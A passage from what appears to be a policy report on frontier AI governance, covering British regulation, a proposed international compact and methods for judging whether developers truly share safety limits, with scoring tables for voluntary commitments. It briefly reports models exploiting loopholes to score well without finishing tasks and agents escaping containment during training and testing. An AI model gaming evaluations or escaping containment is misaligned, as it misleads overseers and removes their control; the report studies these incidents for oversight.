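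The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise a different objection to an earlier parliamentary proposal for a single body to oversee AI in every sector. They warn that such a body might impose the same rules on very different uses and lack the expertise to understand them. This objection applies less to a regulator that deals only with the most dangerous models, which raise similar problems wherever people use them.

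A national law also has limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The British government has rejected a "kill switch" for use in emergencies, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a measure could work only with international agreement. That is true for open weights, but Britain could suspend a hosted service for British customers by itself, which would give a developer that wanted their business a reason to comply. The developer might instead withdraw from Britain, so the threat of suspension works best in large markets.

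Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put more emphasis on an international agreement. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. The committee thinks ministers should not delay protections at home while they negotiate.

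American support for a compact is doubtful. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and that the US government's AI testing centre has about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Time is also short. If Epoch AI's four-month lag holds, open-weight developers that observe no limit will offer the abilities withheld in November 2026 by about March 2027, some eight months before the G20 meets to sign.

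## Judging whether developers have really converged

Developers can only enforce a limit that they actually share, and similar announcements don't prove that they share one. An outside observer can check by asking five questions:

1. Do the developers state the same limit?
2. Would the same evidence trigger it?
3. Has it cost anyone a release, revenue or time?
4. Would they behave differently if rivals dropped it?
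5. Has a breach drawn a response?

Companies acting independently could state the same limit, act on the same evidence and lose money because of the limit, so the answers to questions 4 and 5 are the best evidence that their decisions are connected.

### Where to find the answers

Safety frameworks, terms of service and joint declarations record what developers have promised, but signing is a poor guide to what they do. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris call in November 2026, agreeing to allow some independent testing, and that Google and Meta did not. Yet a British minister had said in October that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but still had no safety framework two years later.

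An observer can check whether the same evidence would trigger a limit at each developer by comparing their written thresholds, then looking at what each did when its models got similar results on a common test. Matching decisions and statements can both mislead. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, so neither revealed what proof of danger it would otherwise have needed. In 2026 both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

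Cancelled releases, long delays and lost contracts are evidence that a developer has given something up to keep a limit. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led it to refuse unrestricted use of its model. A delay is weaker evidence, since usually only the developer explains it, and the real reason may have been fixing bugs or waiting for chips. A joint promise may require no sacrifice if it repeats what the signatories already do, which Hiscott and Hendrycks thought was largely true of the White House Accord. But a limit can be real before a developer has given up anything for it, because its models may not have reached the threshold yet.

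An escape clause shows that a developer has thought about what to do if rivals drop the limit, but not what it would do. Past reversals are better evidence of that. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Each ban may have depended on the others, or each company may have separately wanted the same government contracts.

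If rivals complain about a breach or exclude the offender from a shared programme, they are treating the limit as binding. Silence is harder to interpret. No rival is publicly known to have objected when Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI. But on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving AISI early access, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If the block had covered Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had no choice and its rivals had no breach to object to.

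### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of promises against conduct. It covers the 15 companies that accepted the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

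The average company met 53% of the indicators. The table shows the averages for each commitment and the scores of the top four companies.

| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish reports on major models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
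| Share information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Work on problems such as climate change | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Overall | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% |

Amazon and Meta scored 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%.

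The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, so membership may have raised members' scores. But its members are leading developers, which had more reason to write about safety regardless of membership.

### The Seoul commitments

The safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due in February 2025. That month, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the number of signatories later grew to 20, and that eight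 of them still had no framework by November 2025.

A company can publish a framework without committing itself to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them.

Companies also change their frameworks without saying so clearly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of developers' frameworks. When developers described a revision without publishing a full marked-up copy, readers of the description would have missed 30% of the important changes. For another 34%, they would have learned that something had changed but not what, or in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less open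 about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

Zhu used a version of Anthropic's Claude for the first round of coding and checked the results alone, although repeated runs of the model mostly agreed. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect but stronger in another, which raises the three-quarters figure. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its revisions since version 2.2 of its policy, whereas xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. To know whether developers state the same limit, an observer therefore has to compare the full texts and repeat the comparison after each revision.

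### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to points, with an A worth 4, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

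| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

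### Disclosure and hidden practice

All these studies rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. When Wang and colleagues gave a company no point, it meant only that they had found no adequate public document. On protecting model weights, the average score was 23%. Assuming companies never claimed a precaution they lacked, the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 100%, depending on how many precautions they kept secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good security reasons to say little about these precautions.

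A public document can also make a company look better than it is, since staff may ignore a published policy. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps towards a commitment even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Their study can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no comparable scores from before July 2023.

The Future of Life Institute tried to fill the gaps with a survey, but only five of the nine companies replied, and the institute could not verify their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standard external audits. An auditor with access to internal records could learn far more. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews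 for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

Outsiders can also test released models directly. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models exploited loopholes to score well without completing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, though both companies have safety frameworks. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so Google's best model might do better. Tests like these don't cover how a developer uses an unreleased model in-house.

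### How scoring rules change a ranking

Wang and colleagues gave all 30 indicators equal weight, so a commitment with seven indicators counted more than three times as much as one with two. If they had given each commitment equal weight, Microsoft would have scored 74% and overtaken Google, on 72%. If they had left out work on problems such as climate change, which has little to do with restraint, Anthropic would have come first with 89% and OpenAI second with 85%.

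Companies also got all four points for labelling sound and images if they had no models that produced either. Such a company could have ignored every other commitment and still tied with Apple on 13%. The paper also gives Palantir no points for protecting weights in one place and full marks in another. That discrepancy alone explains why the average is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results.

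The AI Safety Index has similar quirks. It gives existential safety, which has four indicators, the same weight as information sharing, which has ten. It also gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. The index's tables show OpenAI's grade falling since the previous edition because the company missed a C+ by 0.02 points, but the accompanying text still gives it a C+.

Neither ranking measures convergence, because companies can earn the same total in different ways. Amazon and Meta both scored 67% on the White House commitments. Of the two, only Meta showed that outsiders had red-teamed its models, and only Amazon described how it secured its weights. To measure convergence, an observer would have to compare the companies indicator by indicator.

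### Three candidates for a shared limit

The table applies the five questions to three limits that leading developers seem to share. "Unknown" means the public evidence does not support an answer.

| Question | Biological safeguards | Tiered access to cyber capabilities | Containment of agents during training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stated limit? | Partly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all add safeguards above a threshold, but they word the thresholds differently. | Partly. OpenAI withheld one ability, while Anthropic withheld a whole model. | Partly. The White House Accord sets a common aim, but OpenAI's ban on internet access in training is its own rule. |
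| Same trigger? | Partly. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they had proof, but a model that helped make a known poison might cross only OpenAI's threshold. | Unknown. OpenAI has a written cyber threshold, but Anthropic has none to compare with it. | No. After their agents escaped, developers paused different activities for different periods. |
| Any cost? | Partly. Anthropic pays outsiders to find gaps in its filters, but no cancelled release has come to light. | Yes. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. | Yes. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations. |
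| Different if rivals dropped it? | Unknown. OpenAI's escape clause lets it relax its safeguards but doesn't require it to. | Unknown. No leading developer has openly abandoned restrictions. | Unknown. Each developer was responding to its own incidents. |
| Response to a breach? | Unknown. Without an agreed minimum, it is hard to say what a breach would be. | Unknown. There has been no clear breach. | Partly. Victims complained and a safety group sued OpenAI, but there is no public sign that rivals penalised anyone. |

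Biological safeguards are the closest to a common practice, but only among the three leading developers. The index's reviewers thought Meta's framework was inadequate on chemical and biological risks, and Mistral and DeepSeek had no framework. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so two developers with the same list of safeguards may offer quite different protection.

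In October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for industry-wide containment standards and for frontier models to be cut off from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign their letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Developers could form a containment norm without settling this question, because better containment would help whether the main fault lay in the models or in the test networks.

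Most of the unknowns will probably remain until a leading developer openly drops a limit, for example by selling unrestricted hacking abilities to anyone.

### Other explanations for similar behaviour

Developers may behave alike because they face the same laws. Companies that don't publish the documents California requires risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But Stanford Law School notes that California's law contains no ban on deployment, so it better explains why developers publish similar documents than why they set similar deployment limits.

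Government orders can also produce similar restrictions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A norm would be the better explanation if developers kept a limit in countries without such rules, or after a government lifted its order.

Developers may also adopt similar limits because they share customers. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. To rule out this explanation, an observer could look for a limit that developers keep when an important customer asks them to drop it. Anthropic refused such a request from the Pentagon, but one company's refusal doesn't establish a norm. The case for a norm would be much stronger if its rivals had all turned down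 the same work on the same grounds, but xAI is committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

Developers may also adopt similar safeguards because their models reach the same dangerous ability at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported warning signs in biology between May and August 2025, and each could have been reacting to its own tests. If so, a developer whose tests found no danger would see no need for extra safeguards. If there were a shared norm, that developer might add them anyway because its rivals expected it to, or face criticism if it didn't.

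Developers that copy one company's limit are hard to tell apart from developers that share a norm until that company loosens its limit. The imitators would then loosen theirs too, while developers that shared the norm would object.

The retreat from pause commitments looks more like imitation. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But both Anthropic and OpenAI already had escape clauses by then. The two companies may have copied each other or responded separately to tougher competition. If pausing had been a norm, developers that still kept their pledges would have had reason to protest, but by July all four companies the institute named had weakened theirs.
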